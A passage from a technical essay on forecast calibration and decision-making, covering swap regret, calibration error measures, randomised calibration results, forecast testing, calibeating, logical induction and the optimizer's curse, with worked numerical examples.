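One partial remedy is multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within groups of cases as well as overall. In an example from Collina and colleagues' tutorial, half of all patients develop sepsis, but the rate is 80% among women and 20% among men. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated overall but off by 30 percentage points within each group. Multicalibration rules out this forecast, provided the groups were specified in advance.

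A forecaster can also exploit this freedom deliberately. Suppose an umbrella seller has the better forecasts but announces 30% every day. The forecasts are calibrated, the commuter has no regret, and everyone carries an umbrella all year. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasters in this position. It considers randomised predictors whose forecasts the audience can safely best-respond to, and gives an algorithm that finds one close to the best for the forecaster. Its examples are benign, such as an electricity company whose forecasts of strain on the grid encourage people to save energy. But an agent with no swap regret still can't conclude that its source is sharing everything the source knows.

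Hullman adds that calibration guarantees nothing about any individual decision. Two perfectly calibrated models can give different probabilities for the same patient. A theorem about averages is little help to a doctor who has to show, perhaps in court, that a particular treatment was reasonable. For an agent acting on its own estimates, this limitation matters most when a few decisions have much higher stakes than the rest, because the theorem assumes that the agent faces the same decision, with the same utilities, every time.

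### Accuracy is not a substitute

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can go wrong if it concludes from the base-rate forecaster that it should look for accurate forecasts and not worry about calibration. The paper uses the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.

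Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster always announces 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another always announces 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of the rainy days and 80% of the dry days, for a better score of 0.20. An agent has to bet every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. The best response to the 50% forecasts is to bet on rain every day, for a total gain of 40. The best response to the more accurate forecaster is to bet on rain on half the days and on dry weather on the other half, for a total gain of only 30.

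The extra accuracy is real, but the forecasts are overconfident. After a forecast of 0% it still rains 20% of the time, and at these odds the agent should bet on rain whenever the chance is above 10%. If the forecaster announced 20% and 80% instead, the agent would bet on rain every day and get the 40. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the Brier score shares this problem with every bounded scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. Under each such rule, some forecasts score as well as the base rate but leave some agent substantially worse off.

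However, a predictor can be calibrated without losing accuracy. Collina and colleagues explain that correcting each of an existing predictor's forecasts to the observed frequency never increases its squared error. An agent whose forecasts are accurate but overconfident should therefore correct them and keep the information they contain.

### When calibration is only approximate

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so an agent needs to know how much a given amount of miscalibration can cost. The classic measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average distance between forecast and frequency:

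ECE = (1/T) × Σ n(p) × |p − q|,

where n(p) is the number of days with a forecast of p, q is the frequency of rain on those days, and the sum runs over all the forecasts used.

Suppose the agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is only a choice of scale. Then V(a, p) and V(a, q) differ by at most |p − q| for any action a. On days with a forecast of p, the agent may overestimate the action it takes and underestimate the best alternative, each by at most this much, so it loses at most 2|p − q| a day. Averaged over all days, the loss is at most 2 × ECE. Collina and colleagues give this bound as the basic reason for trusting calibrated predictions. The bound holds for any agent with utilities on this scale, and it limits swap regret even when each forecast can have its own replacement action. With an ECE of one percentage point, an agent that takes the forecasts at face value loses at most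 0.02 a day on average.

ECE has two drawbacks as a target. First, it shrinks slowly. No forecasting method can guarantee that ECE falls as fast as 1/√T whatever the outcomes, though an agent that learns from the outcomes directly can typically reduce its external regret at that rate. Second, ECE often exaggerates the harm from miscalibration. In Hu and Wu's example, events forecast at 40% and 60% happen 20% and 80% of the time, so the ECE is 0.2. If the event is rain, an agent that carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would do the same with the corrected forecasts, so the miscalibration does it no harm.

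Kleinberg and colleagues respond by measuring regret directly. Their U-calibration error is the largest external regret that any best-responding agent with bounded utilities could have. If it is low, everyone who takes the forecasts at face value does at least about as well as they would have done knowing only the base rate. They give a randomised forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error per round shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. This is as fast as if each agent had learned from the outcomes itself, even though the forecaster doesn't know the agents' utilities.

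Having no external regret is a weak guarantee, though. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who announces 75% on every day when it rains and 25% on every day when it doesn't. This forecaster has a U-calibration error of zero, since following the forecasts is never worse than following the base rate of 50%. Yet the commuter with the 20% threshold carries an umbrella every day, because both forecasts are above 20%. Someone who had noticed that 25% always means no rain would carry it only half the time.

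To rule out such cases, Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss, or CDL, as the largest average swap regret of any best-responding agent with utilities between 0 and 1. By the equivalence theorem, it is zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The gap between these bounds can be large. Suppose a forecaster uses each of the forecasts 1%, 2%, 3%, up to 100% on 100 days, and every forecast is one percentage point too high. The ECE is 0.01. But if an agent changes its action at a single threshold, a forecast leads it to the wrong action only when the threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency. That happens for at most one of the hundred forecasts, and on those days the right action is only slightly better than the wrong one. Hu and Wu's calculation gives this forecaster a CDL of at most 0.0008. This bound also holds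 for agents with many actions, because Hu and Wu show that considering only single thresholds, with each forecast corrected separately, gives the CDL to within a factor of two.

This gap also allows CDL to fall faster than ECE. Hu and Wu give a forecasting method whose expected CDL is at most of order log T/√T, whatever the outcomes. The swap regret of every best-responding agent therefore vanishes at this rate, however many actions the agent has. An earlier method by Roth and Shi had a regret bound that grew with the number of actions. Only the logarithm in the new rate could be removed, because even when the outcomes are fair coin tosses, chance leaves some agents with regret of order 1/√T. So guaranteeing low swap regret instead of low external regret worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

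### What a single known decision requires

All these measures protect agents whose utilities the forecaster doesn't know. If there is only one decision to make and the forecaster knows its utilities, much less is necessary.

Suppose the commuter, whose threshold is 20%, hears a forecast of 5% on 50 days and 15% on another 50. It rains on 6 of the 5% days (12%) and on 4 of the 15% days (8%). Both forecasts are miscalibrated, and they rank the days in the wrong order. But both are below the threshold, so the commuter leaves the umbrella at home on all 100 days. The average forecast over those days is 10% and it rains on 10 of them, so the predicted and actual totals are both −100. Carrying the umbrella every day would have given a total of −200.

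V(a, p) is linear in p, so an action's average estimate over a set of days depends only on the average forecast. On the days when action a is the best response, if the average forecast matches the frequency of rain, then every action's average estimate matches its average utility. No action had a higher estimate than a on any of those days, so replacing a with another action on all of them would not have raised the agent's average utility. An agent with two actions therefore needs the average forecast to match the frequency of rain only on two sets of days, one for each action, while full calibration requires a match for every forecast value.

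This guarantee doesn't extend to people with different utilities. Someone who loses 1 from carrying an umbrella and 10 from getting wet has a threshold of 10%. They leave the umbrella at home on days with a 5% forecast, when it rains 12% of the time, and carry it on days with a 15% forecast, when it rains 8% of the time. They lose 110 in total, and would have lost 90 by doing the opposite. The same would happen to the commuter after buying a lighter umbrella. So an agent that expects its own utilities to change should want more than this minimum guarantee.

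Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this idea into a general definition. A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions, or negative utilities, if the average loss computed from its predictions equals the actual average loss whenever someone with a loss function in the set uses a decision rule that is optimal for any function in the set. Someone who uses the rule that is optimal for their own loss function then cannot do better on average by switching to the rule for another function in the set. They also know their average loss in advance, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients.

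The definition is most useful when there are more than two outcomes. A forecast for seven possible skin conditions is a list of seven probabilities. Even if all seven are rounded to multiples of 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists, and full calibration sets a separate condition for each. In general, the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Calibrating the probability of each outcome separately is much easier, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that it can leave some agents with large regret.

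Zhao and colleagues prove that full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all possible loss functions, including those with an enormous number of actions. An amount of data that grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes is enough to check and correct a predictor for everyone who chooses among at most K actions. Tang and colleagues show that an agent's swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε if its forecasts are off by at most ε in each action's set of cases, weighted by how common those cases are. Here |A| is the number of actions, and L limits how fast utility can change with the outcome. Unlike the CDL bound, this one gets worse as the number of actions increases.

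Machine-learning engineers use weaker forms of calibration that protect particular groups of decision makers. Confidence calibration requires only that the most likely label be right as often as its probability indicates. Zhao and colleagues show that this is exactly decision calibration for people who must either name a label or say "I don't know", where a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and "I don't know" carries a fixed smaller loss. A hospital choosing between treatments faces a different decision, so confidence calibration doesn't give it this guarantee.

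They also tested their correction method on a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. In one example, a hospital decides whether to treat, and missing a malignant condition carries a large loss. Before the correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the losses computed from the predictions. Afterwards the two almost matched. In a broader test with 500 random loss functions and three actions, the correction clearly reduced the errors in predicted losses but improved the decisions only slightly. In practice, calibration seems to make an agent's expected-utility estimates correct on average, and to change its choices only where the old estimates were on the wrong side of a threshold.

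### Nearly calibrated forecasts

ECE and CDL can change abruptly when the forecasts barely change. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will have it on all of the dry days and none of the rainy ones.

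Machine-learning researchers often prefer measures that treat this forecaster as almost perfect, because their models don't reliably distinguish 49.99% from 50.01%. One such measure, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Another, the smooth calibration error, is always within a factor of two of that distance. A low value of either does not make it safe to best-respond to the forecasts without adjusting them first.

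Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts removes much of the harm. If the distance to calibration is ε, noise with a typical size of about √ε reduces both ECE and CDL to order √ε. In the umbrella example, ε is 0.0001, so the noise is about one percentage point. The noisy forecasts fall above and below 50% about equally often on both kinds of day, so the agent is right about half the time instead of never. The agent does no better than it could with a constant forecast of 50%, but it is no longer harmed by acting on a meaningless difference between forecasts.

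They also prove that, in general, no method of adjusting such forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee an error smaller than order √ε. It is known that no method can guarantee a distance to calibration that shrinks faster than T^(−2/3), so forecasts adjusted this way cannot be guaranteed an ECE or CDL that shrinks faster than T^(−1/3). Hu and Wu's method, which targets CDL from the start, does considerably better, so an agent that will act on its forecasts should train them for that purpose if it can.

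### Checking calibration from a finite record

An agent can rely on these bounds only if it can find out how well calibrated it is. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure testable if it can be estimated from data and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. They point out that expected calibration error (ECE) is actionable but often not testable in practice, while the distance to calibration is testable but not actionable.

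*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why no measure can both bound the swap regret of agents that best-respond exactly and go to zero on growing samples from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite record, no forecast appears twice, so the observed frequency for each forecast is either 0 or 1, and the forecast misses it by at least 1/3. Now consider an agent that names a number a and earns 1 − (a − s)² when the outcome is s. In hindsight, it could have earned at least 1/9 more per day by naming each outcome instead of the forecast, however long the record.

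Rossellini and colleagues avoid the problem with their Cutoff Calibration Error, which checks calibration over intervals, such as all forecasts between 20% and 40%. Its sampling error shrinks as 1/√T. But Bairaktari and colleagues point out that this measure fully protects agents only against replacements that keep the forecasts in the same order. For other replacements, the known bound grows with the number of actions.

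Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full guarantee and change how the agent responds. The agent first rounds the forecast to a multiple of 1/m, up or down at random so that the average stays the same. With m = 4, it rounds a forecast of 40% to 50% with probability 0.6 and to 25% with probability 0.4. Then it takes the best response to the rounded forecast. Many days now share each rounded value, so the frequencies of outcomes on those days are informative. A coarser grid makes these frequencies more reliable but loses detail, so the measure, called SCDL, uses the grid on which the rounding error and the measured decision loss are about equal.

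If SCDL is at most α, an agent that rounds in this way has an average swap regret of at most 4α, for any utilities between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected SCDL of a sample of T cases is at most of order log T/√T, and no measure with this kind of guarantee can improve on 1/√T. For forecasters in general, the sampling error is larger only by a factor of √(log T). The best earlier measures with the full guarantee, such as ECE applied to rounded forecasts, had a slower rate of T^(−1/3).

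*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another such measure, rankECE, and proves that it is also testable and actionable. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) studies the harder case in which the forecast has several dimensions and every best-responding agent should still have low swap regret.

An agent seems to lose little by rounding, and it gains a guarantee it can check. If it would act differently at 50.01% than at 49.99%, it is relying on a distinction that its record probably can't support. But the check assumes that the recorded cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Hullman suspects that people who deploy models in fields such as medicine often test calibration beforehand and only sporadically afterwards. If the patient population changes, a low calibration error on earlier patients is no longer a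 reason to act on the forecasts for new ones.

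## Producing calibrated forecasts without a correct model

Calibration would be much less useful if an agent had to find the true model of its world to be calibrated. Ideally, a forecasting method would stay calibrated whatever happens. In 1985 Oakes and Dawid each showed that no deterministic method (one that computes every forecast from past data by a fixed rule) can do this.

### Weather that depends on the forecast

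In Dawid's construction, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every day with a forecast below 50% is wet and every other day is dry, so each forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days that share it. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore never falls below 0.5. This is a problem even if nobody controls the weather, because a fixed forecasting rule and Dawid's condition together determine a sequence of wet and dry days on which the rule is miscalibrated.

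Suppose a forecaster announces the share of rainy days so far, starting at 50%. The first day is dry, so the next forecast is 0%, and it rains. The forecast returns to 50%, and the third day is dry. The next forecasts are 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. It rains on half of all days and the average forecast approaches 50%, but it rains after every forecast below 50% and never after a forecast of exactly 50%. The weather alternates between dry and wet days, which is a very easy pattern to predict. But a forecaster who noticed it would announce different forecasts, and under Dawid's condition the weather would then change too.

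Oakes used random weather instead. Whenever the forecast is x, it rains with a probability f(x) that never equals x. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace Dawid's version to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 and add a gambler to it. The gambler bets on rain after every forecast below 50% and against it after every other forecast, and can double their money daily at the forecaster's odds.

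The philosopher Gordon Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that such sequences are not rare. He proves that every forecasting method is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense of the word. Bayesian forecasters are nevertheless certain that they will be calibrated. Belot doubts that rationality can require certainty of success at a task where failure is typical, but I think this worry is weaker than it sounds.

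By the same topological standard, the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses never converges, but few people would therefore stop expecting about half the tosses to land heads.

### Forecasting at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If a forecaster tosses a coin to decide between announcing 49% and 51%, the weather can't be wet exactly when the announcement is below 50% unless it depends on how the coin landed. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can make its calibration error arbitrarily small for any sequence of weather, even one that depends on the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts, as long as the weather doesn't depend on the current day's random draw.

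The paper took seven years to appear. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Hart's own short proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather, possibly at random.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. It can then calculate each day's chance of rain and announce that chance, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N).

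The rest of the error comes from luck. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from the sum of the true chances by at most about ½√n. The total over all N forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses each equally often, on T/N days, which gives N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives an average error of ½√(N/T). After N³ days this is 1/(2N), so the expected ECE from rounding and luck together is at most 1/N.

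The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one randomised reply is good against all of them, because each player has finitely many options and may randomise. Without these conditions, there might be a good reply to each strategy but no single reply that is good against all. The randomised reply achieves an expected ECE of at most 1/N after N³ days, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy to use it. Guaranteeing an expected ECE of at most 10% takes 1,000 days, and guaranteeing 1% takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

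The minimax theorem shows that such a method exists but doesn't provide one. Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2021) gives a simple one. For each possible forecast, the forecaster keeps track of how many more rainy days there have been than predicted. Suppose there have been three more rainy days than predicted on days with a 40% forecast, and one fewer on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would increase the excess at 40% but reduce the shortfall at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the expected effect on the sum of the squared discrepancies is almost the same whether or not it rains, so the rainmaker gains little from the choice. Unless some forecast has no discrepancy at all, there is always a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, because a 0% forecast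 can't have a shortfall and a 100% forecast can't have an excess.

All of this requires that the outcome not depend on the announced forecast. Belot notes that randomising does not help if the weather can depend on the forecast that is announced. Real weather meets this condition, but bank failures may not, because depositors who read a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money.

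### How fast the error can shrink

Hart's bound implies that the total calibration error, T × ECE, need not grow faster than T^(2/3). Nobody improved on this exponent for over twenty years. Fair coin tosses force a total error of order √T, and in 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) raised it to T^0.54389 and brought the upper bound below T^(2/3) for the first time, by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave an explicit upper bound of order T^0.662942288.

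A large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Ignoring constant factors, for a million days the new upper bound is about 9,500, Hart's is 10,000, and the lower bound is about 1,800.

Much of this progress comes from a game that Qiao and Valiant invented. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a possible forecast. In each round, one player points to an empty cell, which represents the true chance of rain that day. The other player puts a plus or a minus in it, and may first erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right. A plus marks a forecast at which it has rained too often. The forecaster can correct this by using that forecast on a day when the true chance of rain is lower, which is why the player may erase pluses to the right. The more signs the first player can keep on the board, the larger the calibration error the rainmaker can force. Dagan and colleagues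 improved on the T^(2/3) bound by showing that, in a version where the first player can reuse erased cells, the second player can keep the number of surviving signs to order n^(1−ε) after n rounds on n cells, for some ε > 0.

Their argument uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't give an efficient method. According to Dai and Fishelson, Zhang supplied one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026).

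A deterministic forecaster can't make its ECE vanish on every sequence, but it can do well by measures that ignore tiny differences between forecasts. For example, the forecaster who announced the share of rainy days so far makes forecasts that approach 50%, and changing them all to exactly 50% would make them almost perfectly calibrated. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method whose forecasts are within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of perfectly calibrated ones on any sequence. It also proves that no method, even a randomised one, can improve on the order √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra developed some of the ideas used in the proof.

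In their construction, rain becomes more likely the further the number of rainy days exceeds the number forecast. To catch up, a forecaster must then announce a chance of rain higher than the true one, which is already above 50%, so its high forecasts become miscalibrated. The result replaces the weaker limit of T^(1/3) in total, or T^(−2/3) per day. The result also implies that adding noise to such forecasts, as Hartline and colleagues propose, cannot guarantee an ECE that shrinks faster than T^(−1/4).

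### Passing the test in ignorance

The forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem can produce calibrated forecasts without a model of the weather or any data on clouds or air pressure. So a good calibration record is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about what it is forecasting.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered tests that give a verdict after a finite number of days and that anyone announcing the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the truth is. He showed that someone who knows nothing can also pass any such test with a probability of at least 95%, on every sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the process could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so the theorem implies that a randomised strategy can pass without knowledge of the process. Vovk and Shafer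 extend the idea to any given battery of statistical tests by treating each test as a betting strategy against the forecaster.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an elementary example. A tester assigns a benchmark probability to every possible history of n days, and passes a forecaster if the forecaster gave the history that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster picks one of the 2^n histories at random, declares it impossible, and divides its benchmark probability among the others, so that each of them gets a higher probability than under the benchmark. The forecaster fails only if the history it picked occurs, and over ten days the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

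A tester can avoid Sandroni's result by giving up one of its assumptions. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) note that some tests cannot be passed by an ignorant forecaster, but these tests must also use what the forecaster would have predicted after events that never happened. In practice, a tester usually has only the forecasts actually made.

Sandroni's theorem also assumes that the ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test in which the data may contain a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear after it gave them a very low probability. Someone who knows the process generating the data will rarely fail, because improbable factors rarely appear. But to pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must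 give the correct factors of every number a substantial probability, and anyone could then use its forecasts to factor large numbers. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a test that is even harder to pass without knowing the process. These results limit Sandroni's theorem in practice, but calibration still fails as a test of knowledge, because an ignorant forecaster can achieve it by hedging between neighbouring forecasts, which takes little computation.

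Pomatto drops the assumption that the process could be anything. If the tester knows that the process belongs to a restricted set, such as certain sets of Markov processes, a test can sometimes distinguish experts from impostors. Such a test exists exactly when some weighted average of the processes in the set is far enough from every process in it. The best test then compares the forecaster with a hypothetical Bayesian who starts from such an average. But the tester has to assume that the true process is in the set, which is again the assumption of realizability.

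An agent deciding whether to act on its own forecasts isn't trying to impress a tester, and calibration protects it from swap regret even if the forecasts come only from tracking past forecasts and outcomes. But the agent can't treat a calibrated record as evidence that it understands the process generating the outcomes. If it replaced an informed forecast with one from these methods, it could lose most of the information in the original.

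### Calibeating

In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing its expertise. They start from a way of splitting the Brier score, or average squared error, into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within each group of days given the same forecast. This score is low if the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones well, regardless of the forecast it gives each group.

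Suppose a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 60% of them. On another 50 days it announces 30%, and it rains on 10% of them. The calibration score is 0.065 and the refinement score is 0.165, which add up to a Brier score of 0.23. Announcing the overall rate of 35% every day would score 0.2275, which is slightly better. Yet the forecaster can clearly tell rainier days from drier ones, and changing its 90% forecasts to 60% and its 30% forecasts to 10% would lower its Brier score to 0.165.

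Nobody knows the right labels until the end, so Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. When the original forecaster says 90%, the corrected forecast is the share of earlier 90% days on which it rained. They prove that after t days the corrected forecasts have a Brier score at least as good as the original refinement score, up to an error that shrinks roughly as (ln t)/t. They call this "calibeating" because it beats the original forecaster by that forecaster's calibration score. The result holds for any weather and any original forecasts, even if the frequencies never converge.

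The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated. If the original forecaster always says 50%, the corrected forecast is the share of rainy days so far, which is badly miscalibrated if it rains on exactly the days when that share is below 50%. Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that calibeats the original forecaster and is itself calibrated. An agent can use it to keep whatever skill its model has at telling cases apart, without assuming that the model is correct.

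In their later paper, *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart examine whether these guarantees depend on squared error. Each decision problem has its own way of scoring a forecast, by the loss to someone who takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. They show that the calibration guarantee holds for every bounded score of this kind, but the calibeating guarantee does not hold for all of them.

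For example, suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100. One forecaster announces 0% on 50 days and 20% on the other 50. Another announces 100% on five days and 5.3% on the remaining 95. Both are calibrated, up to rounding, and the second has the better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.08. Someone who loses 10 from getting wet and 0.4 from carrying an umbrella should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 4%. With the first forecaster, they carry it on 50 days and lose 20 in total. With the second, they carry it every day and lose 40, twice as much despite the better Brier score.

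To remedy this, Foster and Hart sort the days by both the original forecast and the new one, and calibeat that finer sorting. This gives a randomised method that works for all bounded scores at once. The simple running average works only for scores that change gradually with the forecast, which excludes decisions with a sharp threshold.

### Logical induction

So far the forecaster has predicted events such as rain, and could easily work out what its own rules imply. A small agent must also estimate consequences of what it already knows that it hasn't had time to compute, such as a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard for such estimates and an algorithm that meets it.

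"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The traders are computer programs that work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Their trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can buy at 49.999 cents and switch to selling at 50.

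A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if they occur under some assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple logical rules, with the theorems proved so far. A reasoner's prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and such a reasoner is called a logical inductor.

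The algorithm brings in more and more traders over time, caps what each can lose, and combines their trades into those of a single firm. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's new trades can gain at most $2^(−n), however the claims turn out, so the firm's total gain never exceeds $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so none can. Suitable prices always exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

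Calibration follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a program can generate a list of claims that the market keeps pricing at about 70 cents, and 80% of them turn out to be true. A trader could buy a little of each and make about 10 cents per share on average. But a trader with limited losses can't keep buying while it waits years for proofs of earlier claims. The calibration theorem therefore guarantees only that, among the claims priced in a certain range, the share that are true keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it, and that if the share settles down, it settles within the range. A related theorem shows that the average error goes to zero when proofs arrive promptly enough.

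The algorithm is deterministic, so Dawid's construction can be adapted to it as a claim that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a series of such claims converge to 50 cents. Any one of the claims is easy to settle once its price is known, but the traders can't profit from which side of 50 cents the price falls on, because they can't respond to arbitrarily small price differences. The calibration theorem likewise uses ranges with slightly blurred edges, so it doesn't contradict Dawid.

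The self-trust theorem concerns what a logical inductor expects of its own later prices. Let φ be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the claim's price on some chosen later day is above p and 0 if not. Then, with an error that vanishes over time and a slight blurring of H,

E(φ × H) ≥ p × E(H),

where E is the market's expectation today. Suppose a claim's price is 60 cents today, and the market expects it to be either 90 or 30 cents next year, with equal probability. On the assumption that it will be 90, today's market already gives the claim a probability of about 90%. An agent with such beliefs has a reason to leave a decision to its later self, which will have had more time to think.

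By itself, this is no better evidence than a coherent Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated. It counts for more in a logical inductor because the logical induction criterion also makes the inductor's prices actually calibrated, in the sense of the calibration theorem, even if no trader has the correct model.

But all these theorems are about the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could price every false claim at 99 cents for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion. No program can calculate, for every claim, how long it will take the price to come within 10 cents of its final value. Such a program could always return an answer that was high for provable claims and low for disprovable ones, which logicians have shown is impossible. The published algorithm is also far too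 slow to run on anything but toy cases. Hart's theorem implies that 1,000 days are enough for an expected ECE of 10%, but logical induction has no comparable figure.

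## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

An agent that maximises expected utility acts on its highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it is too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the estimate for each option is right on average. An agent that chooses this way many times should expect to get less utility, on average, than it estimated.

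### Three worthless options

Suppose an agent chooses among three options that each have a true value of 0. The true value is what the agent would calculate if it had unlimited time, money and computing power. Each of its estimates is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so if the agent picks that option, it overestimates its gain by an average of 0.85. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and around 2 with thirty.

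Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any true values. The option the agent chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and a true value no higher. The difference between estimate and true value (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as great for the chosen option as for the best one. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

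Overestimation is worst when all the options have the same true value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. The 2006 paper put the average disappointment at 0.22, but a reader found a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised the figure to 0.54. So an agent can usually pick the best option and still overestimate its value substantially. Errors that all the options share do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others.

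Advertising companies encounter the curse when they predict how likely users are to click on each ad and then bid on behalf of the ads with the highest predictions. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, found calibration errors of more than 3% on the selected ads in a large real dataset when they did not correct for selection.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and to combine it with a prior, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of options are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have an error variance of σ². An option with an estimate of V then has an expected value of

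(σ² × m + τ² × V) / (σ² + τ²).

This formula moves every estimate towards m, and moves it further the noisier the estimates are. If m is 0 and both variances are 1, it halves every estimate. The highest of three raw estimates is then 1.20 on average, and the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average. The halved estimate also averages 0.60, so the agent is no longer disappointed on average. In the original example, an agent that knew all the options were worthless would set τ² to 0 and shrink every estimate to 0.

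The raw estimates are right on average among options with the same true value, but when the agent chooses, it knows the estimates and not the true values. Among options with the same raw estimate, the halved estimate is right on average. Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no further correction for having picked the highest estimate, because the posterior already takes account of all the data.

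"All the data" includes the estimates for the options that did not come out highest. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, consider an experiment with ten treatments. The treatments' true yields have a standard deviation of 1, half of their variance comes from a factor that all ten share, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the best treatment has a measured yield of 3.25. Someone who looks only at that number will shrink it to 0.65. Someone who also knows that it was the highest of the ten should expect a true yield of only 0.40, because the nine lower measurements are evidence that the shared factor is low.

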